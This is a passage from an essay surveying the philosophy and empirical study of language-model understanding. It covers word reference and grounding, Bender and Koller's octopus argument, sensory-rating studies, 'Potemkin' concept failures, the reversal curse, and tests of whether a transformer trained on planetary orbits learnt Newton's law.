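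*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies externalism to language models. If ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, they have said nothing about the mathematician Peano. Now suppose that Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads this sentence in a short article and texts it to a friend. The proof was Gödel's, so what Luke says is false, but it is still about Peano. Luke has had no contact with Peano, and his one substantial belief about him is wrong, but his word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

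The text that models train on has the same kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen deny that it is bare form. The history can fix what a word refers to even if the user knows nothing about it. Whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, as Luke does and the ants do not, and they leave that question open. Belonging might require an intention, perhaps only an implicit one, to use words as others do, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than young children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

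They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learnt to converse through the screen, most people would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano. This is a good reply to the claim that isolation alone rules out reference, but a critic can say that Izzy's human mind supplies the intentions that a language model lacks. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a related point about Luke. A speaker can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so externalism does not directly imply that a system without intentions can refer.

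Newly invented names are a harder case. If a model finds an error in a program and makes up a name for it, the model has no earlier use of that name to inherit. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) calls this the novel reference problem, a challenge to the view that models, like libraries, only pass on what people have written. If the new name does refer to the error, the model seems to have contributed something of its own.

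Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, restate Harnad's problem for neural networks, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of sights, sounds or movements.
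- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure that they mean the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts, such as a database.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Harnad's solution falls short because linking "dog" to a stored image of a dog joins one representation to another and does not explain what connects the image to dogs. Training on images is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model needs the right causal history with the world, which they think reinforcement learning from human feedback can help provide. If raters prefer true answers, training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking facts. But raters also reward answers that merely sound right, so this training connects those states to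 facts only loosely.

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a grounded model understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. The same question applies to externalism, since Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reject all attempts to find grounding in the models themselves. Their diagram shows two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On one, the person consults reliable sources and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. A separate arrow shows people's direct connection to the world through experience, and the model's route has no such arrow. The people who wrote the training text had seen snow or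 been to Paris, or had learnt from others who had. The model picks up patterns that their experience left in the text. Floridi and colleagues say that this gets round the grounding problem without solving it, because inheriting those patterns does not give the model grounding of its own.

Externalists can accept most of this description. They agree that a model's connection to Paris runs through people, but so does Luke's connection to Peano, and they do not consider his connection inferior for that reason. Floridi and colleagues reply that human concepts rest on bodily experience and on practices in which speakers answer for what they say. The two sides disagree about whether borrowed grounding is enough, and no test of a model's answers could settle that. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers working on language technology agreed that a model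 trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### The bear and the catapult

Bender and Koller predicted specific failures. They gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model trained only to predict text, and printed the first five replies. One advised A to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. Another told her to put the sticks over her head, and a third consisted of the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" followed by a news report about a bear. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that no model trained purely on text could solve this problem.

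These predictions have not held up. By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière had pointed out that models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. Chatbots now give practical advice about both the catapult and the bear. A defender could credit the images and human ratings used in training chatbots, which the argument allows as possible sources of meaning. That would protect the claim about pure text prediction, but the claim would then have little bearing on the chatbots people use.

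Bender and Koller's mistake seems to be assuming that, because people constantly find new things to say, the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This treats it as a version of Block's machine, which can only look things up. But the small network in the previous section learnt from arbitrary tokens to add numbers that it had never seen together. A learner can therefore learn a general procedure from form alone, whether or not the tokens mean numbers to it.

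The paper also contains a way to avoid refutation. Other researchers had trained translation systems on separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller admit that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. Anyone who gives that answer every time a model succeeds has turned a behavioural objection into an in-principle one, and can no longer cite GPT-2's advice about bears as evidence.

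One of Bender and Koller's predictions does hold. The octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects, and a model that cannot take in images cannot say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Piantadosi and Hill accept this but disagree with Bender and Koller about whether it shows a complete lack of meaning or only a gap in it.

### What people know about flowers

If text leaves such a gap, it should be widest for knowledge that comes from the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), using two large collections of ratings by English speakers. In one, 829 people rated words on seven features not directly tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience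 things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts.

The researchers gave the same instructions to four models from 2023. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing. The comparison of senses and movements covered 4,442 words, and the comparison of the other features covered 5,553.

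For each feature, Xu and colleagues compared a model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with one another. The table counts the features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Trained on images | Non-sensory features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
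| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models captured much of how words make people feel. GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.90 with the human average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But neither model's ratings matched people's on any sense or movement.

GPT-4 did much better than the paper's title suggests. On sight, touch, and actions of the hand and arm, its ratings matched individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings matched each other. This may be because training on millions of people's writing averages out the quirks in any one person's ratings. GPT-4 fell short of that level on hearing and smell, and on movements of the legs, mouth and torso.

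Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The first would be a gap in the training data that better text could fill, so only the second supports the idea that grounding is necessary. The study's results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The ratings also do not show whether a model understands what a word means. They measure what it knows about human experience, and Xu and colleagues note that people born blind can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do.

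### Adding pictures and actions

The study also gives some idea of how much training on images helps. GPT-4, which had such training, rated the concreteness of words much as people did, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.71 for GPT-3.5. In general, it improved most on the features that people associate with sight. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2.

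On other features, the models with images did no better. The correlation for how exciting a word is was 0.64 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gemini did not reach the human level on any sense, including sight, and on some features it was further from people than PaLM 2. The gap on hearing was 4.16 standard deviations for Gemini and 3.44 for PaLM 2, and the gap on mouth movements was 2.53 for Gemini and 1.68 for PaLM 2.

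Images may not explain all of GPT-4's improvement. Its gap on taste was 0.05, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5, even though people's ratings for taste and sight are almost unrelated. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. The companies changed much more than the images between models, and they have not published enough detail for anyone to isolate the effect of images. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

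Xu and colleagues hope that sensor data and robotics will help with the features that language captures poorly, but their study did not include a model trained on a robot's movements. Floridi and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Carta and colleagues trained language models in interactive environments, with feedback on their actions. The models' language then matched their actions better, though only in limited domains. Floridi and colleagues also cite research by Jones, Bergen and Trott, in which models trained with images picked up on some features of pictures but differed from people in how they treated an object's orientation and the actions it allows.

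Floridi and colleagues think that none of these methods provides real grounding. They say that a photograph is a representation made by people, and that even a robot processes sensor data without experiencing anything. Their case is stronger for photographs than for robots. When a robot's camera records a cup, nobody has described the cup for it, so the robot's connection to the cup does not come from a human author. Human vision also depends on signals from the eye. Floridi and colleagues can reply that people experience what they see, but then their objection is about consciousness, and better performance by robots would not answer it. They acknowledge that philosophers still dispute whether a sufficiently rich connection through sensors and movement could amount to grounding.

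They do link the lack of grounding to one familiar kind of error. Hallucinations are plausible, confident and false statements produced by a model, and Floridi and colleagues consider them inevitable. A model might write that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, they say, because it has no independent access to Paris to check. They define hallucination more broadly than usual. For a person in situation *h*, an answer is sound when

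P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

In other words, a well-informed person must be able to draw every claim in the model's answer from reliable sources. Anything else counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. In one of their examples, a customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna answers a question about programming. The answer may be correct, but it fails the test because the company's documents do not support it.

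This definition may be useful to a company that wants its chatbot to keep to approved documents, but it does not explain why models get some facts right and others wrong. A text-only model has no more direct access to Paris when it places the Eiffel Tower there than when it places it in Berlin. Most people have never checked the tower's location themselves either. Attributing hallucinations to a lack of grounding therefore only redescribes the errors. The octopus argument did predict specific failures, but its predictions about practical advice and arithmetic were wrong, and its prediction about picking out objects applies only to models that cannot take in images. The ratings give some support to the weaker idea that text teaches less about the body than about other things.

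## Concepts defined correctly and applied wrongly

When researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, it correctly answered that the first line must rhyme with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete a poem in this scheme whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then said, when asked, that the two words do not rhyme. Unlike Bender and Koller's octopus, which could not build a catapult because it had never encountered a coconut, GPT-4o seemed to have all the knowledge its task required. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls such failures "potemkins", after the sham villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great, and argues that no person would give this combination of answers.

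### Following a rule and answering for a claim

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who is learning to add 2 repeatedly. He does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher could give him a second rule for interpreting the first, but he could misapply that too. Wittgenstein concluded that grasping a rule takes more than having the right formula in mind, and that it shows in how someone applies the rule. On this view, a person who can recite that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, but gets the count wrong whenever she writes one, has learnt little more than the wording of the definition.

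Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom explained understanding in terms of inference, a view called inferentialism. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, but it does not treat "that's red" as implying "that's coloured" or as ruling out "that's green". According to Brandom, someone who makes a claim is committed to what follows from it and can be asked for reasons. The conceptual-role theory that Piantadosi and Hill used to defend language models requires a word to have the right relations to other words. Inferentialism also requires the speaker to be answerable for the inferences.

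Both views can support an in-principle objection. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) cites Sambrotta's argument that language models follow statistical patterns, whereas people follow norms of inference. If so, a model could apply every concept perfectly and still only behave as if it were following those norms. Researchers can test the behavioural version of the objection, which is that a system trained on what people write about a concept may learn to define it without learning to use it.

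Wittgenstein's pupil also raises a problem for testers, because any finite list of correct answers is compatible with a rule that gives a wrong answer at the next step. Teachers can usually ignore this because hardly anyone misunderstands "add 2" the way the pupil did.

### Why exams work for people

Mancoridis and colleagues build their argument on that fact about people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way, so one good question can expose the mistake. To make this precise, they let *X* be all the texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation *f* gives each text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. *F*ₕ contains every interpretation a person might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* for which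 the following holds:

if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the right concept. This guarantee covers only human misunderstandings. If *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that models might have, contains a misunderstanding no person has, a model can pass the keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams made for people are valid for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. It would be enough for every interpretation in *F*ₗ to also be in *F*ₕ, because a model that misunderstood the concept would then fail the keystone questions, as a person would.

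For their experiment they used a definition as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then gave the models three tasks:

- Classification: decide whether an example fits the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics doctoral students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had checked for biases.
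- Generation: produce an example under constraints, such as one that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- Editing: change an example so that it fits the concept, or so that it no longer does.

A separate test measured what Mancoridis and colleagues call incoherence. Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a new query, the researchers showed the model each one and asked whether it was an example of the concept. They ran two small reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, on this test but not on the three tasks. The table gives the percentage of errors on the three tasks, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly, and the percentage of the model's own examples on which it contradicted itself.

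| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 1.5 |
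| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 | 11 |

The self-contradictions show that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often had no stable idea of a concept, not even a mistaken one like that of the person with the 5-8-5 haikus. On game theory, Claude contradicted itself about half the time, no better than chance. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, almost never contradicted itself, yet it failed more than half of the edits.

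### What the failure rates measure

The published rates for classification and incoherence are twice those in the table because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates on yes-or-no tasks, where guessing produces 50% errors, so that a score of 1 would mean guessing. Correcting for guesswork is reasonable, but a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 sounds as if the models got most classifications wrong, when they got nearly three quarters right. The rates for generation and editing are ordinary error rates and shouldn't be halved.

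A more serious problem is that people can also define things they cannot apply, as students often do when they memorise definitions for exams. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition may be too weak a keystone, and mention a student who can state the quadratic formula but hasn't yet shown that she can use it. They therefore simulated longer keystones, which also required correct classifications, and then checked whether the model could answer ten further questions correctly. The longer keystones helped only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, which someone who is right 95% of the time would meet only about 60% of the time.

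The study reports no human scores on any of the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think people would not make, and "soft" is convincing. But people who can define Pareto optimality might still fail the generation task. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. The models had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of such outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. Each model had one attempt per game-theory concept. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time, and GPT-4o failed 78% of the time. On psychological biases, GPT-4o failed only 18% of the generation tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none. Some of the game-theory failures may therefore come from the difficulty of keeping track of the numbers. Game theory also strongly affects the overall result for editing, because it accounts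 for 630 of the 791 graded edits.

The grading may also contain some errors. In one item, models had to change the payoffs for a couple deciding how to dress for a date so that the game became symmetric, meaning that swapping the players would make no difference. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, an online display of the test items, shows GPT-4o's answer as correct and a very similar one from Gemini as incorrect. In the displayed part of Gemini's answer, both players get the same payoff in every outcome, which does make the game symmetric.

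Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human graders. When a model answered a benchmark question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers in a separate query. It also had to grade versions of those answers into which it had deliberately put a subtle error. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Overall, 31% of the grades rejected the model's original answer or accepted an altered one. Mancoridis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on potemkins, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. But people who understand a concept also overlook subtle errors.

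Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, accept the rhyme example but reject the comparison with a sham village, because GPT-4o had something behind the façade: it could explain the scheme and recognise its own mistake. They argue that the mechanisms a model uses to explain a task may be separate from the ones it uses to perform it. Similarly, when Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described adding the ones and carrying, as taught in school, but it had used a different method.

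Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its hold, or how reliably those mechanisms control the output. GPT-4o may have sound mechanisms for rhyme that don't reliably control what it writes. Its errors alone can't show this, because a model without such mechanisms could make the same errors. For another task, balancing parentheses, Rai and colleagues examined the mechanisms directly and found that models failed because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

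### Newer models

The models in the Potemkin study are now old, and the closest thing to a retest on newer ones is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which uses visual puzzles instead of the 32 concepts. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, mostly with little time to reason. Besides solving the puzzle, each model had to write a program for the rule, classify five pairs of grids, make a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

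The three American models solved 84–89% of 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way, but each of the five models passed all five further tests on between 21% and 58% of those puzzles, and on between 1% and 8% of 50 new ones. These results are less bad than they look, because a model that passed each of five independent tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues checked for this by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with five repeats of a single test. Most of the apparent gap between different uses of a rule may therefore be ordinary unreliability.

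They also report that when a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, its answer agreed with its program only 21.1% of the time. This is nearly true by definition, because a wrong answer will usually conflict with a correct program. The figure shows that most of these mistakes did not come from a mistaken rule, but it does not show how often a model with the right rule goes wrong.

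The pattern also differed from that in the Potemkin study. Writing the program was among the hardest tests and working backwards was the easiest, so the models could often use a rule that they could not state in full. The scoring explains part of this, because a program had to work on many grids and a backward answer on only one. People's scores on the five tests are again missing. Beger et al. required only that at least one colleague who had not designed a new puzzle could solve it in the ordinary way.

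Tasks that require a decision provide clearer cases of a model failing to apply its own rule. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) analyses the errors of a poker-playing agent that had to state its rule and its estimates before each move. In 33.4% of the errors, the rule was right and the estimates were plausible, but the decision did not follow from them. In one hand, the rule was to raise if the agent's chance of winning exceeded about 0.22. The agent estimated its chance at 0.42, called this "marginal strength", and did not raise.

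Something similar happens in medicine, according to *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer-care decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not reflect it. Some models listed several treatments when they should have chosen one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, but mainly because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one.

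### The reversal curse

Inferentialists would also expect a speaker to accept the simplest consequences of a claim. Anyone who says that Mary is Tom's mother is committed to Tom being Mary's child. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, a model might name a celebrity's parent correctly but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent's name.

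Models could usually draw the reverse conclusion when the original sentence was in the prompt, so the trouble was in retrieving a fact learnt during training, not in understanding what "mother" implies. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this diagnosis with controlled experiments that separated a model's grasp of inverse relations from the order in which facts appeared in training, and found that the order caused the failures. A model that learns to predict the next token from "Tom's mother is" practises producing "Mary" after "Tom", but not "Tom" after "Mary". When the training data contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical.

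Changing the training method also helps. Some methods hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in, so that it also learns to predict earlier words from later ones. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines one family of models trained this way and warns that reversing a statement is not always a valid inference. For example, "Tom is an actor" does not imply that any given actor is Tom.

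A model that can state a fact in both directions may still not hold it as a single piece of knowledge. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversal improved only when training explicitly made the model predict the name it would later have to produce. Its analysis of the models' internal states suggests that the two directions were stored as separate entries. An inferentialist could say that such a model has learnt two facts where a person would learn one and infer the other. That is a fair description of how the model stores the fact, but it does not show that the model cannot make the inference, since it can do so from a sentence in its prompt.

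### Right actions with wrong explanations

The Potemkin study looked for good explanations followed by bad performance. Chacón Sartori found this in one engineering task and the opposite in another. In each task, a model (Claude Opus 4.5 in the cases he illustrates) repeatedly changed settings, said why the change should help, and saw the results. He counted an action as successful if performance improved, and an explanation as successful if the measurements changed as the model had predicted.

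The first task was to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them into machine instructions. The model's actions succeeded 72% of the time and its explanations 41%. In one case, the model predicted that its change would reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22%. On the second task, tuning the training of a neural network, the explanations succeeded 90% of the time and the actions 60%. In one case, the model correctly identified that a change of training method had made the process unstable, but the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17 after the model's fix.

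Chacón Sartori thinks the difference comes from what the model could observe. A compiler gives little information about why a program got faster, so the model relied on rules of thumb from its training data, which often worked. A network in training gives direct readings of what is going wrong, which help with diagnosis but do not settle how to fix it. He acknowledges that he did not vary observability on its own and that the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, one had 12 possible settings and the other had 24. It is still unknown whether the pattern holds in other domains.

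Chacón Sartori presents the results as an illustration of the inferentialist objection, but they are weak evidence for it, because engineers also find fixes that work for reasons they misjudge, and doctors can correctly diagnose diseases they can't cure. The best speed-up in the cache example was also only 1.27%. He says that coherent explanations conceal the gap between knowing and doing, but he assumed the explanations were coherent because the model had to answer in a structured format, and didn't measure their coherence. Still, the study gives users a practical reason not to treat a fluent explanation as a sign that the advice will work, or good results as a sign that the explanation is true.

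### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to have a model check its own examples. This would have caught "soft", since GPT-4o recognised that the words did not rhyme. But the check catches only mistakes the model can recognise, and it can also reject good answers, as it did with the third cousins. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on only 2% of its examples and still failed 52% of the edits, so consistency is a poor guide to whether a model is right.

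When a rule is exact, a program can apply it. A model that has written a correct program for a grid puzzle can run it on the next grid, and a poker agent can use a line of code to compare two numbers. This makes the larger system more reliable without changing the model, but it doesn't help with concepts such as the sunk cost fallacy, which nobody can reduce to a short program. For those concepts, more reasoning before the answer may help. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that models recognised what a character knew far more often than they used it to predict or judge the character's behaviour, and that interventions narrowed the gap.

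Training on application is the most direct remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. Mancoridis and colleagues recommend building potemkin detection into training, but did not try it. Queloz and Beckmann expect further training to be enough if a model already has a sound mechanism that it fails to use, but think a model without one needs deeper pretraining. Work on the reversal curse gives some reason for caution, because training in both directions corrected the answers but apparently left the model with two separate entries for the same fact. Similarly, practice at writing haikus might improve a model's haikus and do little for its sonnets.

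Wittgenstein's view implies that a correct definition is weak evidence that someone can use a concept, and the Potemkin results support this for the models tested. But the view implies the same about people, and it does not predict which uses of a concept a model will get wrong. Inferentialism might have led us to expect the reversal curse, but the order of words in the training data explains that failure better. Saying that GPT-4o wrote "soft" because it had not grasped the rule restates the mistake without explaining it.

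## Planetary orbits predicted without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move around the sun in ellipses. Astronomers could then predict where a planet would be, but they could not explain why. Later that century, Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers falling apples, tides and the paths of satellites. Language models learn by predicting, and critics suspect that this training, like Kepler's work, yields accurate predictions but not the explanation behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training a neural network on planetary orbits. Its predictions were excellent, but it had not learnt Newton's law.

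### Knowing what depends on what

In *Understanding*, a survey of philosophical work on the subject, Grimm imagines a woman in a café whose knee knocks a table and spills her coffee. Someone who hears about this from a reliable witness knows that the knock caused the spill, but may still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Grimm argues that people who understand why it spilled can answer such questions, because grasping how a system works means being able to anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Woodward (1997) similarly argues that a good scientific explanation shows both why we should have expected the result and how it would have changed under different starting conditions.

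Newton's law meets this demand:

F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here F is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's laws imply that if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would just escape. Kepler's ellipse describes only the path that the planet actually follows, so it can't be used to predict this.

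The answers also have to be right. In Grimm's café example, a shaman believes he made the coffee spill by willing it. He can say what would have happened if he hadn't willed it, but his explanation is false, so he lacks what Grimm calls objective understanding.

Some philosophers doubt that understanding requires any special ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports Emily Sullivan's argument that even to know a traffic light is red, one must be such that one would have got the colour right had it been different. But both sides would presumably hesitate to say that a system understands gravity if it got the what-if questions wrong. The objection to predictive systems is therefore about their behaviour, because a system that learned what usually follows what, but not what depends on what, should make mistakes when the conditions or the questions change.

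### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with between one and ten planets. They recorded the positions of the bodies every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 steps and gave each step its own token, which turned each solar system into a sequence of tokens, like a text. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next token. It had 109 million weights, far fewer than commercial language models, and its training data contained no text.

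The network predicted a planet's next position in solar systems that were not in its training data. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position. The network could also generate long orbits accurately.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learnt by giving it small amounts of data on new tasks and observing how it extrapolated. They call this test an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from examples in one way rather than another. Under Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, and this state determines what happens next. A network that had learnt this should extrapolate according to the state.

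The probe is easier to follow in a simpler world from the same study. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares this world to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on the first pad and calls out "left", "right" or "stay" at each step, and the network receives only these calls. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave the frog on pad 2, while "right, right, stay" leaves it on pad 3. The researchers gave each pad a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences, and recorded the labels it gave to other sequences. They repeated this 100 times, with new random labels each time.

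One measure, respecting states, is how often the network gives the same label to two sequences that end on the same pad. The other, distinguishing states, is how often it gives different labels to sequences that end on different pads. Pads 2 and 3 have different random labels about half the time, so a network that tracks the frog's position should label them differently about that often. A network that labelled everything 1 would respect states perfectly but distinguish none, so the researchers needed both measures. They rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

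With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, although it always predicted legal moves. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both learnt by predicting the next token, so the training objective alone does not explain the transformer's low scores.

The state of a solar system consists of continuous quantities, so for the orbits the researchers compared the network with an "oracle" that had direct access to the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly identical states.

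### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on force directly. They trained it further on the force vectors, which give the strength and direction of the pull on a planet, at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and looked for the law behind its predictions with symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. Two of them were:

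F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

F ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

Three of the five laws did not include distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true state, the search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search itself worked.

The safer conclusion is that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. The five formulas don't show that the network contained five laws of gravity, since all five came from the same network after the same training. A formula search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, and it may well return a different one each time. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network extrapolates "as if" it constructed a different law for each sample.

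Another complication in the test is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true values from every test orbit in the extra training, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The search then returned F ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which is still wrong, although it correctly has the force weakening with distance.

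The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* points out that a network like this could predict how points of light move across the sky but could not get a rocket to the moon. A rocket fires its engines and leaves its old orbit, so its designers need to know how it would move under forces that no planet in the training data experienced.

### Large models with the same data

The title of MIT's article is a question about large language models, but the main experiments used small networks trained on orbits or games. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not retrain these models, so they put the data in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and gave the strength of the force at ten of them. The model had to supply the missing values and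 was not told that they were forces.

Anyone who recognises Newton's law can use one known force to calculate the force elsewhere on the orbit. In the published example, the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance there is 728.3, and multiplying the two gives 0.0212, which should stay the same throughout the orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the force is 0.0212 / 656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

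Most of the models' predictions were poor, although symbolic regression found simpler formulas for them than for the small network's predictions. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. They may not have recognised that it applied, or may have had trouble writing out hundreds of calculations without a calculator. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covered only five solar systems. Developers have since replaced all three models.

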